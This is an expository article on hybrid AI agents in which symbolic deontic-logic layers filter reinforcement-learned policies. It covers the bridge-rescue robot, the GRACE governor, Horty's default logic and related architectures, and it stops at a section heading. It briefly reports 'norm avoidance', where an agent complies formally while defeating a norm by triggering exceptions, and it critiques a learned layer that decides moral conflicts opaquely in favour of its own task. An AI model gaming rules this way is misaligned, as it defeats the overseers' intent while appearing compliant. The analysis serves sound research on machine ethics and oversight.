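# Symbolic Rules and Learned Policies in Hybrid Agents, and Where They Disagree

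## What the two layers are and what each one does

Some artificial agents divide the choice of what to do between two parts. The symbolic layer holds explicit rules and uses logical inference to derive what the agent ought to do in its current situation. The learned policy picks the agent's next step and is trained by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. Work on these hybrid agents belongs mainly to machine ethics, the study of how to make autonomous machines behave ethically, and most of the experiments use small simulated worlds. Newer proposals apply the same division to agents that run on large language models.

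### The bridge world

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a robot that must deliver a parcel from the northern shore of a stretch of water to a spot on the southern shore as fast as possible. The only way across is a narrow bridge. People wander around the map and sometimes fall into the water. The robot can also push someone in by stepping onto the bridge tile where they are standing. Anyone in the water drowns after a certain time unless the robot helps.

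Most people would expect the robot to wait until a pedestrian has cleared the bridge, and to abandon its delivery when somebody is drowning. These expectations conflict when one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, blocking the robot's way to the rescue. Baum and colleagues ask only that reasons can justify the robot's choice in this case, and set aside which choice is morally right.

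Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, turned the story into a simulation. Its basic version is a seven-by-seven grid with one bridge. One person crosses the bridge. A second walks along the southern shore, reaches a dangerous spot, falls in and drowns 15 time steps later. A collision on the bridge always ends with a fall into the water.

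A learning algorithm needs this story in mathematical form, usually as a Markov decision process. A *state* is a full description of the world at one moment, here the robot's position and each person's position and remaining time afloat. A *primitive action* is a single step the agent can execute directly. Baum and colleagues give the robot six: a move in each compass direction, idling, and pulling a person out of a neighbouring water tile. Transition probabilities specify how likely each next state is after each action. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after every step. For the delivery alone, Dargasz sets the reward to 1 for reaching the destination and 0 for everything else.

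A *policy*, written π, maps each state to an action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

$$r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Dargasz trained with γ = 0.9. A delivery on the tenth step is then worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and one on the twentieth about 0.14, so the policy learns to deliver quickly even though the system contains no instruction about speed. The training method, Q-learning, estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and the best actions afterwards. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate. In Dargasz's simulation, a neural network computes the estimates.

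Rules such as a duty of rescue are awkward to write in grid coordinates, so a *labelled* Markov decision process adds a function that assigns to each state the set of statements that are true in it. The bridge world has two labels, B (someone is on the bridge) and D (someone is drowning), which give four combinations. Apart from a note on whether two duties clash in the current state, the rules have only these labels to work with, and D is the same whether the drowning person has fourteen steps left or two.

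### Rules and rewards

The symbolic layer uses the vocabulary of deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with notions such as the obligatory, the permissible and the forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists more than a dozen such notions, but three are enough for most hybrid agents, and two of the three follow from obligation. Write O(*p*) for "*p* is obligatory" and ¬ for "not". In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, defined prohibition F and permission P accordingly:

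$$F(p) \equiv O(\neg p) \qquad P(p) \equiv \neg O(\neg p)$$

An act is forbidden when the agent has an obligation not to do it. Otherwise it is permitted, even if it is pointless. For example, a robot just north of an occupied bridge tile must not move south, but it may move west or idle.

Dargasz further divides obligations by what they require of the robot. A *moral constraint* is an obligation to avoid something while carrying out the task, such as not pushing anyone off the bridge. A *moral goal* is an obligation to bring something about, such as a rescue, and the robot may have to set the parcel aside for it. The agent can meet a constraint just by ruling out certain steps, but to meet a moral goal, its learned side must be able to do what the goal requires, and ruling out steps doesn't teach it how.

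Dargasz writes down one plausible way to use rewards alone, with 1 for the delivery, minus 1 for pushing a person into the water, and 1 when everyone has been rescued. Leaving aside the delivery reward and before discounting, a robot that pushes one person in and then rescues everyone earns zero, as does a robot that leaves people to drown. Nobody decided that these two courses of action are equally good. Their equal totals follow from the chosen numbers, and somebody who disagrees has to choose other numbers and train the robot again.

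Rules make the decision explicit. "If D, rescue" and "if B, do not push" are default rules, meaning that each holds unless a stronger one defeats it. Ranking the first above the second settles the case where they conflict, and an overseer can read and reverse that ranking. Increasing the bonus for the parcel does not change what the rules require. However, "if D, rescue" does not account for how likely the rescue is to succeed, whereas a reward for rescues encourages the policy to take that likelihood into account.

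### The common scheme

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, give the two-layer design its most general form. GRACE stands for Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment. The starting point is an ordinary agent, which updates an internal state *b* from what it observes and then acts by a single function, *a* = π(*b*). GRACE replaces that function with three lines:

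$$\Phi_{\text{perm}} = \mathrm{MM}_{b_t^{\mathrm{MM}}}(o_t)$$

$$a_{\text{prop}} = \mathrm{DMM}_{b_t^{\mathrm{DMM}}}(\Phi_{\text{perm}},\, o_t)$$

$$a_t = \mathrm{Guard}_{b_t^{\mathrm{G}}}(a_{\text{prop}},\, \Phi_{\text{perm}},\, o_t)$$

Here *o*ₜ is the observation at time *t*, and the subscripts *b* mark each module's own internal state, which consists of its memory, its beliefs and, for the first module, its rules.

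The Moral Module (MM) is the symbolic layer. It outputs the permitted set, Φ_perm, which contains action types. An *action type* (Jahn and colleagues say "macro action type") is a description that a course of action can satisfy, such as "report the risk" or "protect this patient's data". An action type differs from a primitive action such as dialling a number, which may be part of reporting a risk, depending on whose number it is.

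The Decision-Making Module (DMM) is the learned policy, or another agent the designer wants to contain. It receives the observation and the permitted set, so it can plan within the rules from the start. It outputs one proposed primitive action, *a*_prop.

The Guard is a filter that compares the proposal with the permitted set before the agent executes its final action, *a*ₜ. If the proposal fits no permitted type, the Guard blocks it and may either send the policy back to choose again or suggest an alternative. Jahn and colleagues require a match with at least one permitted type. The earlier filter from Baum and colleagues was stricter, leaving only steps that fit every obligation in force.

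"Permitted" has a slightly different meaning in GRACE than in the logical definition, where everything not forbidden is permitted. GRACE's permitted set contains the action types that the prevailing rules call for, so when it has a single member, that member is in effect an obligation. The set can also contain two action types that exclude each other. Jahn and colleagues imagine a language model working as a therapy assistant, whose patient says he is going to the park to hurt himself and asks it not to intervene. One rule calls for reporting the risk, another for respecting the patient's wish, and no ranking between them exists yet. Both action types enter the permitted set, and the learned policy chooses between them. The three lines are less clear about the opposite case, where no rule applies and the set is empty. Read strictly, they would have the Guard block every proposal, because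 it would have nothing to match one against. In the bridge world, the sensible reading is that the robot continues its delivery when nobody is on the bridge or in the water.

The advisor sits outside the three modules and may be a human overseer, an expert committee or some other source of norms. It reviews what the agent did and the state in which the agent did it. If the advisor has no objection, it returns nothing. Otherwise it returns a triple (*a*, φ, P), which means that action *a* was wrong, the agent should have done something of type φ, and the reason is P. For example, a robot that idles beside a drowning person would receive (idle, rescue, D).

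Dargasz's program works this way, with some differences of detail. When the robot is directly north of a pedestrian on the bridge and nobody is in the water, the label is B. The symbolic layer derives the constraint against pushing, and the filter rules out the step south. The robot waits one time step, the pedestrian moves on, and the robot crosses. When somebody falls into the water, the label D activates the duty of rescue, and a separate network that Dargasz trained only for rescues takes control. If both labels hold and the duties conflict, a robot whose advisor has taught it to rank rescue higher walks straight on and knocks the pedestrian into the water.

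Dargasz has run that agent only in simulation, and the advisor was a program with hand-written rules. GRACE is so far mainly a design. Jahn and colleagues point to two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and say a full implementation is under way. The therapy assistant is hypothetical.

### Where the design comes from

The idea of a separate component that vets actions predates its combination with learning. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, report that the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning is generally credited to Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, whose *ethical governor* for autonomous weapons dates from 2009. The governor intercepted every proposal that involved lethal force, turned the available information into logical statements, and checked these against prohibitions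 and obligations from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoed any proposal that violated a prohibition or failed to meet an obligation. If it allowed the proposal, it then searched for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position that would do the least collateral damage. The group later adapted the design to monitor conversations between Parkinson's patients and their caregivers.

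Winfield's group in Bristol took a different approach with its *consequence engines*. A robot simulates each candidate action, including what the people and robots around it are likely to do, scores the outcomes by measures such as how close a human comes to danger, and picks the action with the highest weighted sum. This sum is closer to a reward than to a rule. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) nonetheless places Arkin's governor, the consequence engines and GRACE in one lineage. Arkin's idea of a governor is still in use. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines a learned estimate of ethical risk with symbolic checks for robots that handle objects.

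Reinforcement learning researchers developed a similar approach while working on safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to automatically generate a filter, called a shield, from a specification in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time. The shield doesn't need access to the learner's inner workings, but someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes the ideal shield as one that steps in if and only if the system would otherwise be sure to violate the specification.

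Neufeld and colleagues combined the two lines of work in a *normative supervisor*, a theorem prover for deontic logic that sits in the control loop of an already trained agent. They tested it on a "vegan" Pac-Man, which must not eat ghosts. In the ordinary game, eating ghosts raises the highest possible score in their maze from 1,370 points to 2,170. At every step the supervisor receives the list of possible moves and removes those that could amount to eating a ghost, and the policy chooses the best remaining move. If no move complies, the supervisor selects the least bad one by counting the norms each move would keep and break. The supervisor filters moves before the policy chooses, whereas GRACE's Guard comes after the choice.

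The programmers had to write the supervisor's rules in advance. Baum and colleagues instead proposed an agent that starts with no rules and builds them from an advisor's criticism.

### Four ways to disagree

When two parts of an agent share a decision, they can disagree, for example about what an obligation means. In Dargasz's work, the obligation not to push people off a bridge has two versions. The simulated advisor counts it as a violation if the robot enters the bridge while somebody is on it. The network that guards the bridge learned from penalties for actual pushes, so under its guidance the robot follows a pedestrian onto the bridge.

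The layers can also conflict when the policy never learned the permitted route. Dargasz tested a map with two bridges, one blocked by a person who never moves. A policy trained without the filter had learned only the shorter route, across the blocked bridge. With the filter on, the robot kept trying to enter that bridge and never delivered its parcel, although the other bridge was free.

The symbolic layer takes the situation as given when it decides whether a rule applies, but the policy helps bring that situation about. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) calls the resulting problem *norm avoidance*, in which the agent formally complies with a norm but defeats its purpose, for instance by deliberately triggering an exception. If eating an orange ghost no longer counts as a violation in some states of a Pac-Man game, an agent whose policy maximises the score has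 an incentive to reach those states.

The remaining disagreement is over the facts. Every rule-based layer depends on an earlier step that turns raw observations into statements such as "someone is drowning". Dennis and Fisher found that the systems they surveyed either kept this step very simple or had the answers supplied from outside, and Arkin's group explicitly assumed that its robot could tell targets apart accurately. In GRACE, each module keeps its own internal state, so the modules are not guaranteed to agree about the situation. If the symbolic layer fails to detect the person in the water, the duty of rescue never enters the permitted set, and the filter has no basis for stopping the robot from walking past.

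## How the symbolic layer decides what is obligatory

Suppose the symbolic layer correctly represents that one person is on the bridge and another is in the water. It has a rule for each person, but the robot cannot follow both. Standard deontic logic, a formal system for reasoning about obligations, cannot handle this conflict. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) note in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* that two contradictory obligations make everything obligatory in that system. The robot would have a duty to rescue, a duty not to rescue, and a duty to do anything else. A symbolic layer therefore needs a logic in which one rule can override another while the remaining rules still work.

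Baum and colleagues, Dargasz, and Jahn and colleagues all borrow such a logic from the philosopher John Horty. In his paper *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), default rules provide reasons. For example, the fact that somebody is drowning is a reason to rescue them because a default rule leads from that fact to the rescue.

### From facts to binding rules

A *default theory* consists of a set of facts *W*, a set of default rules of the form X → Y, and a priority order <, where δ < δ′ means that rule δ′ is stronger than rule δ. The order may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Horty's lecture slides, *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, use the stock example of Tweety the penguin. Birds fly, penguins don't, and the penguin rule is stronger because it is more specific. Rankings can also come from reliability or authority. In Dargasz's reason-based agent, they come from the advisor's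 criticism.

A *scenario* S is any subset of the rules, in effect a guess about which ones to go by. Write Prem(δ) and Conc(δ) for the premise and conclusion of a rule, Conc(S) for all the conclusions of the rules in S, and ⊢ for "logically implies". Relative to a scenario, a rule δ is

- *triggered* if the facts and the accepted conclusions imply its premise: W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ);
- *conflicted* if they imply the opposite of its conclusion: W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ);
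- *defeated* if some stronger triggered rule δ′ has a conclusion that, given the facts, rules out the conclusion of δ: W ∪ {Conc(δ′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(δ).

The binding rules are those that are triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is *proper* if it equals its own binding set:

$$S = \text{Binding}(S)$$

The two sides of the equation differ if S contains a rule that does not bind or leaves out one that does.

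Chains of rules complicate the test. The rule "if A, then A" passes it because its conclusion serves as its own premise, even when nothing else supports A, and Horty does not count the result as proper. Other theories have no proper scenario. For example, a theory may contain a default that A holds and a stronger rule "if A, then not A". If the default is accepted, it triggers the rule that defeats it, but if it is rejected, nothing defeats it and it remains binding. The bridge agents avoid both problems because their rules have labels as premises and action types as conclusions, so no rule can trigger another. They therefore always have at least one proper scenario, though it may be the empty one.

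### The bridge dilemma

Rule 1 is B → C: if somebody is on the bridge, do not push them. Rule 2 is D → R: if somebody is drowning, rescue them. The robot stands directly north of the pedestrian, and the way to the drowning person leads straight through. Dargasz's program checks whether any single primitive action fits both duties, finds none, and adds the clash to the facts:

$$W = \{B,\; D,\; \neg(C \wedge R)\}$$

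Two rules allow four scenarios. Both rules are triggered in all of them, since B and D are facts.

| Scenario | Conflicted | Binding, no ranking | Binding, rule 2 ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither rule | none | {1, 2} | {2} |
| {1} | 2 | {1} (proper) | none |
| {2} | 1 | {2} (proper) | {2} (proper) |
| {1, 2} | 1 and 2 | none | none |

In the second row, accepting rule 1 gives C, which together with ¬(C ∧ R) implies ¬R, so rule 2 is conflicted. Only rule 1 binds, so the binding set matches the starting scenario. The third row is the same with the rules swapped. The empty scenario fails because nothing in it stops either rule from binding. Accepting both rules fails because their conclusions contradict the facts, and a contradiction implies everything, including the negation of each conclusion, so both rules are conflicted.

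Without a ranking, there are two proper scenarios. If rule 2 ranks higher than rule 1, it defeats rule 1 in every row, because it is triggered and R together with ¬(C ∧ R) implies ¬C. Only {2} remains proper, so the robot must carry out the rescue, including the push.

The ranking matters only when the duties conflict. If the robot can reach the drowning person without using the bridge, ¬(C ∧ R) is no longer one of the facts, and {1, 2} is the only proper scenario whether or not the rules are ranked. Baum and colleagues worked through the same cases with "wait" instead of "do not push" as the conclusion of rule 1 and found the same pattern.

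The ranking can settle this conflict only if the definition of defeat includes the facts. Horty's slides use a shorter test, under which a stronger rule defeats a weaker one if their conclusions contradict each other by themselves. That is enough for Tweety, because flying and not flying are contradictory whatever the facts are. But rescuing one person and not pushing another are contradictory only because of where everyone is standing. Under the shorter test, rule 1 would therefore not be defeated, and {1} would stay proper despite the ranking. Baum and colleagues include the facts in their definition, so rule 1 is defeated.

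Even their definition has a gap when there are three or more duties, because defeat compares rules only two at a time. For example, in some state one constraint might allow the robot to go west or idle, a second to go west or east, and a third to idle or go east. Any two of them share an action, but all three together share none. No rule contradicts any other, so none is defeated, however the advisor has ranked them. Dropping the highest-ranked duty therefore yields a proper scenario, just as dropping the lowest does. This problem doesn't arise in the bridge world, which has only two duties, but it could with a larger set of constraints.

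### Two accounts of "ought"

The unranked dilemma leaves two proper scenarios, so it is still unclear what the robot ought to do. Each scenario generates an *extension*, which contains everything that follows from the facts and the scenario's conclusions. One extension contains C and the other contains R.

Horty distinguishes two ways to derive obligations from extensions. On the *conflict account*, something is obligatory if at least one extension contains it. The robot then ought to rescue and ought not to push, although it can't do both. On the *disjunctive account*, something is obligatory only if every extension contains it. Neither C nor R is in both extensions, but "C or R" follows from each, so the robot has a single obligation to do one or the other.

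Horty's slides give both definitions under different names, one as the practical version of "brave" reasoning and the other as "cautious" reasoning. The example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Under one default rule, Quakers are pacifists, and under another, Republicans are not. Neither rule is stronger. If the rules are read as statements about what ought to be, the brave version yields both an obligation for Nixon to be a pacifist and an obligation for him not to be, while the cautious version yields neither.

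Dargasz and Baum and colleagues print the two definitions the wrong way round, with "each" extension for the conflict account and "any" extension for the disjunctive one. An account that demands agreement among all extensions cannot produce conflicts, so the labels fit only Horty's way. Dargasz's own formula for what the agent ought to do also follows Horty's version. For proper scenarios S₁ to S*ₖ* it reads, in slightly tidied notation:

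$$O\Big(\bigvee_{i=1}^{k}\ \bigwedge_{\delta \in S_i} \text{Conc}(\delta)\Big)$$

The agent must satisfy all the conclusions of at least one proper scenario. The slip therefore affects the text but not the agent's behaviour.

How one judges that behaviour does depend on the account. On the conflict account, the robot breaks a duty whatever it does. On the disjunctive account, it can do everything required of it, which suits the aim of an agent whose choices are always justified by its own reasons. But the disjunctive requirement is very weak. In the state above, rule 1 excludes only the step south, which is the step the rescue requires. Each of the robot's six primitive actions therefore complies with one duty or the other, so "C or R" excludes none of them. The robot could even ignore both people and work on its delivery, and still comply.

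An extension includes the facts, so both definitions, taken literally, also make it obligatory that somebody is drowning. Dargasz's program avoids this by treating only the conclusions of the accepted rules as obligations.

### Breaking a tie

An agent obliged to do one or the other must still choose between them. The reason-based agent picks a proper scenario at random. Dargasz justifies this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Horty calls arbitrary choice "sensible, actually", but adds that it is hard to codify as a relation of logical consequence. If the reasoning includes a random choice, the same premises support different conclusions on different occasions.

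The random choice also favors pushing, because in the algorithm as Dargasz writes it out, the agent draws again at every time step. Suppose each draw is fifty-fifty and the robot idles whenever rule 1 wins. If the pedestrian stays put for three steps, the chance that rule 2 wins at least once, and the robot pushes, is 1 − (1/2)³, or 7/8. The robot can still push after waiting but can't undo a push, so the longer the conflict lasts, the closer the random choice comes to always pushing. An agent that drew once and kept to the result until the conflict was over would not have this bias.

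GRACE instead leaves the tie to the learned layer. In Jahn and colleagues' Case 2, the therapy assistant starts with two rules that have slots for particulars. The privacy rule says that if a piece of data X is sensitive, the assistant should protect X. The wish rule says that if the patient explicitly wishes for X, the assistant should follow that wish. The wish rule outranks the privacy rule. In each conversation, the symbolic layer fills the slots with whatever has come up, such as this patient's address or wish not to talk about family. Two instances of the same rule are never ranked against each other, so if a patient expresses two incompatible wishes, the order among the rules can't determine which one to follow.

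After an advisor's criticism, the assistant also has a risk rule, which requires it to report foreseeable harm and outranks the privacy rule. In Case 4, the patient on his way to the park wants no intervention, and his message triggers the risk, privacy and wish rules. Reporting the risk would disclose his location, so the risk rule conflicts with the privacy rule and defeats it. Reporting would also go against his wish, but neither the risk rule nor the wish rule outranks the other. The proper scenarios are therefore {risk} and {wish}, so the permitted set contains two mutually exclusive options.

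Jahn and colleagues present this as a way to use the learned layer's strengths. It can estimate how likely the patient is to harm himself and whether an intervention would succeed, neither of which appears in the rules. But they also let it consider the effect on its own task, and in their worked example it makes the call because that best fits its goal of giving appropriate therapy assistance. If the same assistant were trained to keep patients satisfied or coming back, it might well stay silent under the same rules and rankings.

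In Case 4, the learned layer decides whether to override the wishes of a suicidal man, which is a moral question. Jahn and colleagues object to single-policy agents because nobody can inspect the grounds of their decisions or find a place to contest them. The same objection applies here to Jahn and colleagues' own design. The symbolic layer does help by narrowing the choice to two options and making the conflict visible, so that an overseer can add the missing ranking. Until somebody does, the decision is as opaque as it would be without the rules, and the learned layer leans towards the assistant's task.

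In Case 4, the permitted set also no longer contains the privacy duty, even for an assistant that decides to respect the wish and report nothing. Such an assistant has no need to disclose the patient's location, but no rule now requires it to keep the location secret. Defeat requires the stronger rule to be triggered but doesn't require the agent to act on it, so the risk rule can remove the privacy rule even if the assistant then respects the wish instead.

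*Reasons as Defaults* also covers a richer theory in which default reasoning itself determines the ranking. A rule could then rank the risk rule above the wish rule in an emergency, while leaving their order open elsewhere. In this theory, a rule can also disable another without supporting the opposite conclusion. In Horty's example, a captain orders an action, a major forbids it, and a colonel orders everyone to ignore the major. The captain's order then stands, although the colonel has expressed no view on the action. A therapy assistant could use such a rule when a patient is reading lines from a play, where talk of self-harm is not evidence of risk. Dargasz's agent and GRACE, as specified, have neither device and use one fixed order.

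### Fixed rule bases and arguing stakeholders

Dargasz notes that a reason-based agent could in principle use a formalism other than Horty's logic. The theorem prover in Neufeld and colleagues' normative supervisor uses *defeasible deontic logic*, which, like Horty's, has rules that hold by default and a superiority relation among them. In this logic, when two applicable rules clash and neither is superior, neither obligation follows. Hatschka and colleagues single it out because the other deontic logics they know of lack efficient provers and cannot handle rules that yield to exceptions or stronger rules.

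Jahn and colleagues object that the supervisor's prewritten rule base must already capture the full moral complexity of the setting, which is hardly possible for a general-purpose system. The objection is fair, but it concerns the source of the rules and has little to do with the logic, since a designer could give learned rules to a theorem prover. A prewritten rule base also has an advantage at the start of operation, when Dargasz's agent has no rules yet and walks past drowning people until the advisor objects.

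Both designs use a single body of rules, so people who disagree about the norms have to settle their disagreement before the agent can use the result. The *Jiminy* architecture, by Liao and colleagues, instead handles the disagreement within the agent. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes Jiminy as taking in the preferences and arguments of several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement, and working out which actions the agent has the right to perform. Its method comes from formal argumentation, which represents arguments as points in a graph and attacks between them as arrows. A defeated argument can be restored if another argument defeats its attacker. For instance, an emergency might suspend the ban on speeding, and news that it was a false alarm would restore the ban.

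In the therapy case, the patient could argue from his wish, the clinic from its duty of care and a regulator from the law on disclosure. The outcome would depend on which arguments remain undefeated, and an overseer could see whose argument was defeated and by what. Jiminy also has procedures for dilemmas in which no action complies with every norm, so it offers an alternative to both the coin toss and the learned layer. According to the thesis, Jiminy is weakest in large, continuous or uncertain environments, where the consequences of an action are unclear. People turn to learned policies to handle these same environments.

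Hatschka and colleagues use another approach, *answer set programming*, in which a solver searches for sets of statements that satisfy a program's rules. They write norms as *weak constraints*, which a solution may violate but only by incurring a penalty, and the solver looks for the solution with the lowest penalty. Each penalty has a level and a weight, and a violation at a higher level outweighs any number at lower levels. They illustrate this with Plato's dilemma, in which a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner and then has to take a child to hospital. The hospital duty is on level 3 and the dinner promise is on level 2, so the solver chooses to break the dinner promise.

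Levels behave much like Horty's ranking. Within a level, weights add up, so three lesser duties of weight *k* can together balance one duty of weight 3*k*. In Horty's system, by contrast, a stronger rule defeats any number of weaker rules that clash with it. But weights bring back some of the arithmetic of rewards, and somebody has to choose the numbers.

### Duties that begin with a violation

Unlike the rules described so far, some obligations arise only because the agent has already broken a rule. Logicians call these *contrary-to-duty* obligations. For example, a driver has a duty not to cause an accident, but a driver who does cause one must stop and help. Any agent that can fail needs such rules, and this includes agents with learned policies.

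The standard test case has three norms for a holiday cottage: there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. The second norm is contrary-to-duty, and the third is an ordinary exception to the first. Hatschka and colleagues use the example to show several separate difficulties.

Standard deontic logic cannot express the second norm without contradiction. In that system, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. A white fence is a fence, so a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, but the first norm forbids one.

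Under the original norms, a white fence is still a violation, and painting it white is the least the owner can do to set things right. Repairing the norms by treating the second as an exception, "no fences, except white ones", changes its meaning, because the owner of a white fence would then have done nothing wrong. An agent built on the repaired version could put up a white fence whenever one was useful.

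The seaside exception should also cancel the duty to paint the fence, since a fence by the sea violates nothing. Hatschka and colleagues therefore attach the exception to both the ban on fences and the duty to paint them. For contrary-to-duty obligations in general, they use a weak constraint that penalises any solution in which the agent fails to do what the primary duty requires but does not acquire the secondary duty. They use the method as a filter for Pac-Man and report performance comparable to that of the supervisor based on defeasible deontic logic, with results they consider ethically preferable.

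Horty's test handles only part of the fence case. The fence is entered as a fact, along with a default rule against fences and another that any fence should be painted white. The fact contradicts the first rule's conclusion, so that rule is conflicted in every scenario, and the only proper scenario contains the painting rule alone. The agent derives the right next step, but its list of obligations no longer includes the duty to have no fence. It helps to state duties as future actions, as GRACE does with its action types, because the presence of a fence doesn't contradict "take the fence down". The duties to take the fence down and to paint it may then clash, and the advisor has to rank them.

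The bridge robot needs no extra rule for one contrary-to-duty obligation. If it pushes somebody in, the label D becomes true and rule 2 requires a rescue, just as it would for a person who fell. But its rules can't express a duty that depends on who was at fault, such as reporting the collision afterwards, because neither B nor D records what the robot has done.

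## What counts as fulfilling an obligation

The symbolic layer derives an obligation, such as "rescue" or "not push", but the robot acts in single steps. Before the robot can fulfill the obligation, something has to determine whether a step such as moving east counts as rescuing. Dargasz's simulation has two criteria for this, one in the advisor's hand-written rules and one in the rewards that train the networks, and they don't match.

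### From single steps to action types

Jahn and colleagues place *macro actions* between primitive actions and action types. A macro action is a whole course of events, written as an alternating sequence of states and primitive actions, *s*₀*a*₁*s*₁*a*₂ and so on. An action type φ is a test that each such sequence passes or fails. They borrow the philosopher Donald Davidson's observation that the same movement can be moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. Moral rules mostly use descriptions like "committing murder", while a policy outputs something closer to the finger movement.

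To connect the levels, they write

$$a \models_s \varphi$$

for "action *a*, taken in state *s*, accords with type φ". In a predictable world, with the agent's later steps already fixed, a program could check this by running events forward and testing the resulting sequence. Usually, though, a single step can begin many different sequences. A step towards a drowning person is the start of a rescue if the robot keeps going and arrives in time, and the start of a failed attempt if it doesn't. It is unclear whether the step accords with "rescue" when the chance of success is 90%, or when it is 10% and every alternative is worse.

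Jahn and colleagues don't settle what counts as fulfilling an obligation, and they warn that the question may be moral as well as technical. In GRACE, the learned policy may estimate the probability that a step will turn out to be of a permitted type, and the Guard's check may be exact or probabilistic. When the therapy assistant proposes a call to report a risk of self-harm, the Guard can check whose number it is, but not whether help will arrive in time.

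### One step for a goal, many for a constraint

Dargasz needed a definition that a program could compute. Let 𝒯₁(φ, *s*) be the set of first steps of all the courses of action that fulfil φ from state *s*. A step accords with φ if it belongs to this set. For a moral goal, the set has exactly one member, the step chosen by the network π_φ that Dargasz trained for that goal:

$$\mathcal{T}_1(\varphi, s) = \{\pi_\varphi(s)\}$$

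The reasoning is that an earlier rescue is better than a later one, so the robot owes its best effort, and fulfilling the duty becomes an optimisation problem. For a moral constraint, the set contains every step with a low enough estimated risk of violating it:

$$\mathcal{T}_1(\varphi, s) = \{a : \text{risk}_\varphi(s, a) \le 0.8\}$$

The risk estimates come from the network that guards the bridge. Dargasz trained it as an adversary to find the action most likely to push somebody in. The training used 30,000 randomly arranged episodes of one step each, so the network estimates risk only one step ahead.

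Under the definition for goals, whatever the rescue network does counts as rescuing, so a badly trained network that made the agent walk in circles would still fulfil the duty. Only the advisor has an independent standard for detecting this failure.

The definition also creates conflicts. Because the rescue set contains only one step, any constraint that rules out that step conflicts with the rescue, even if a slightly slower rescue would succeed. In 1,000 test episodes on the basic map, the robot detected 44 conflicts and pushed people into the water 44 times. Dargasz notes that the robot could wait one step on this map and still reach the drowning person in time, so these conflicts result largely from how rescue is defined.

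On this map, a collision always throws the person into the water, so the correct risk is either 1 or 0 and a threshold of 0.8 looks harmless. The network's estimates for most collisions lie between 0.98 and 1.01, but in three of the roughly fifty listed states they are only 0.81 to 0.84, so a threshold of 0.85 would have let the robot push somebody in. In all three, the second pedestrian is next to the robot or on the same tile, which does not change the risk to the person on the bridge.

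The threshold matters more when the outcome of a collision is less certain. Dargasz also ran the robot, without retraining the networks, on a map where a collision pushes the person into the water only half the time. If the network had learned the correct risk for that map, it would have estimated 0.5, and the filter would have allowed a collision with an even chance of pushing someone in. Dargasz calls such thresholds *ethical hyperparameters* because they look like technical settings but shape the agent's moral behaviour. Dargasz argues that the advisor should teach them to the agent instead of the programmer choosing them, but leaves open how that teaching would work.

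Goals could have a threshold too, so that any step would count as rescuing if the expected return for the rescue stayed above some value τ. With a suitable τ, waiting one step for the bridge to clear would accord with both duties, and the conflict would disappear. But an overseer would see a robot standing still despite a binding duty to hurry, with nothing in the rules to explain why. Dargasz instead proposes stating the threshold in a rule about priorities, which ranks the duty not to push above the duty to rescue if some safe step still leaves a good enough prospect of rescue. This uses Horty's richer theory, in which rules can set the ranking, and lets the overseer read the threshold in the rules.

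### In time or eventually

Whether the robot may wait also depends on what it has a duty to achieve. Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of property that a course of events can have. If a *safety property* fails, it fails at some definite point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. A *liveness property* requires something to happen eventually, so no finite history can rule it out. Write σ for an infinite course of events, *u* for a finite beginning and *u*β for that beginning continued by β. Then:

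- *P* is a safety property if every σ that violates *P* has a finite beginning *u* such that *u*β violates *P* for every β.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite *u* has some continuation β such that *u*β satisfies *P*.

"Nobody ever drowns" is a safety property, because once somebody has drowned, no later rescue can undo it. Dargasz contrasts this with a person who can't climb out of the water but isn't in danger of drowning. The duty to get this person out eventually is a liveness property. A robot that has idled for a thousand steps may still rescue the person on the next one, so its idling so far never proves a breach. A filter that blocks forbidden steps therefore can't enforce the duty, and an advisor who judges one step at a time could never show that any one idle step violated it.

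Goals, like constraints, can be safety properties rather than liveness properties. For example, "nobody ever drowns" and "the robot never pushes anyone in" are both safety properties. The ban on pushing would hold if the robot weren't there, but preventing drowning requires the robot to intervene, which is why Dargasz treats it as a goal. The thesis connects this difference to the doctrine of doing and allowing, the contested view that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

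"Rescue" can therefore mean at least three things: getting the person out as quickly as possible, before they drown, or eventually. Dargasz suggests teaching the robot the first two as separate duties, with rescuing people before they drown ranked above not pushing, and not pushing ranked above rescuing them as quickly as possible. The robot would then push only if it had no time to wait for the bridge to clear. It would still help somebody who was merely stuck. To follow this ranking, the robot has to judge how much time is left, but in the main experiments Dargasz hid the drowning timer from the networks.

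Dargasz argues that a robot that hurries also serves the other two duties. This holds when there is one victim but can fail when there are two, because the quickest way to get both out of the water may be to start with the nearer one, even if the other has less time left and drowns while waiting.

### The reward as a second definition

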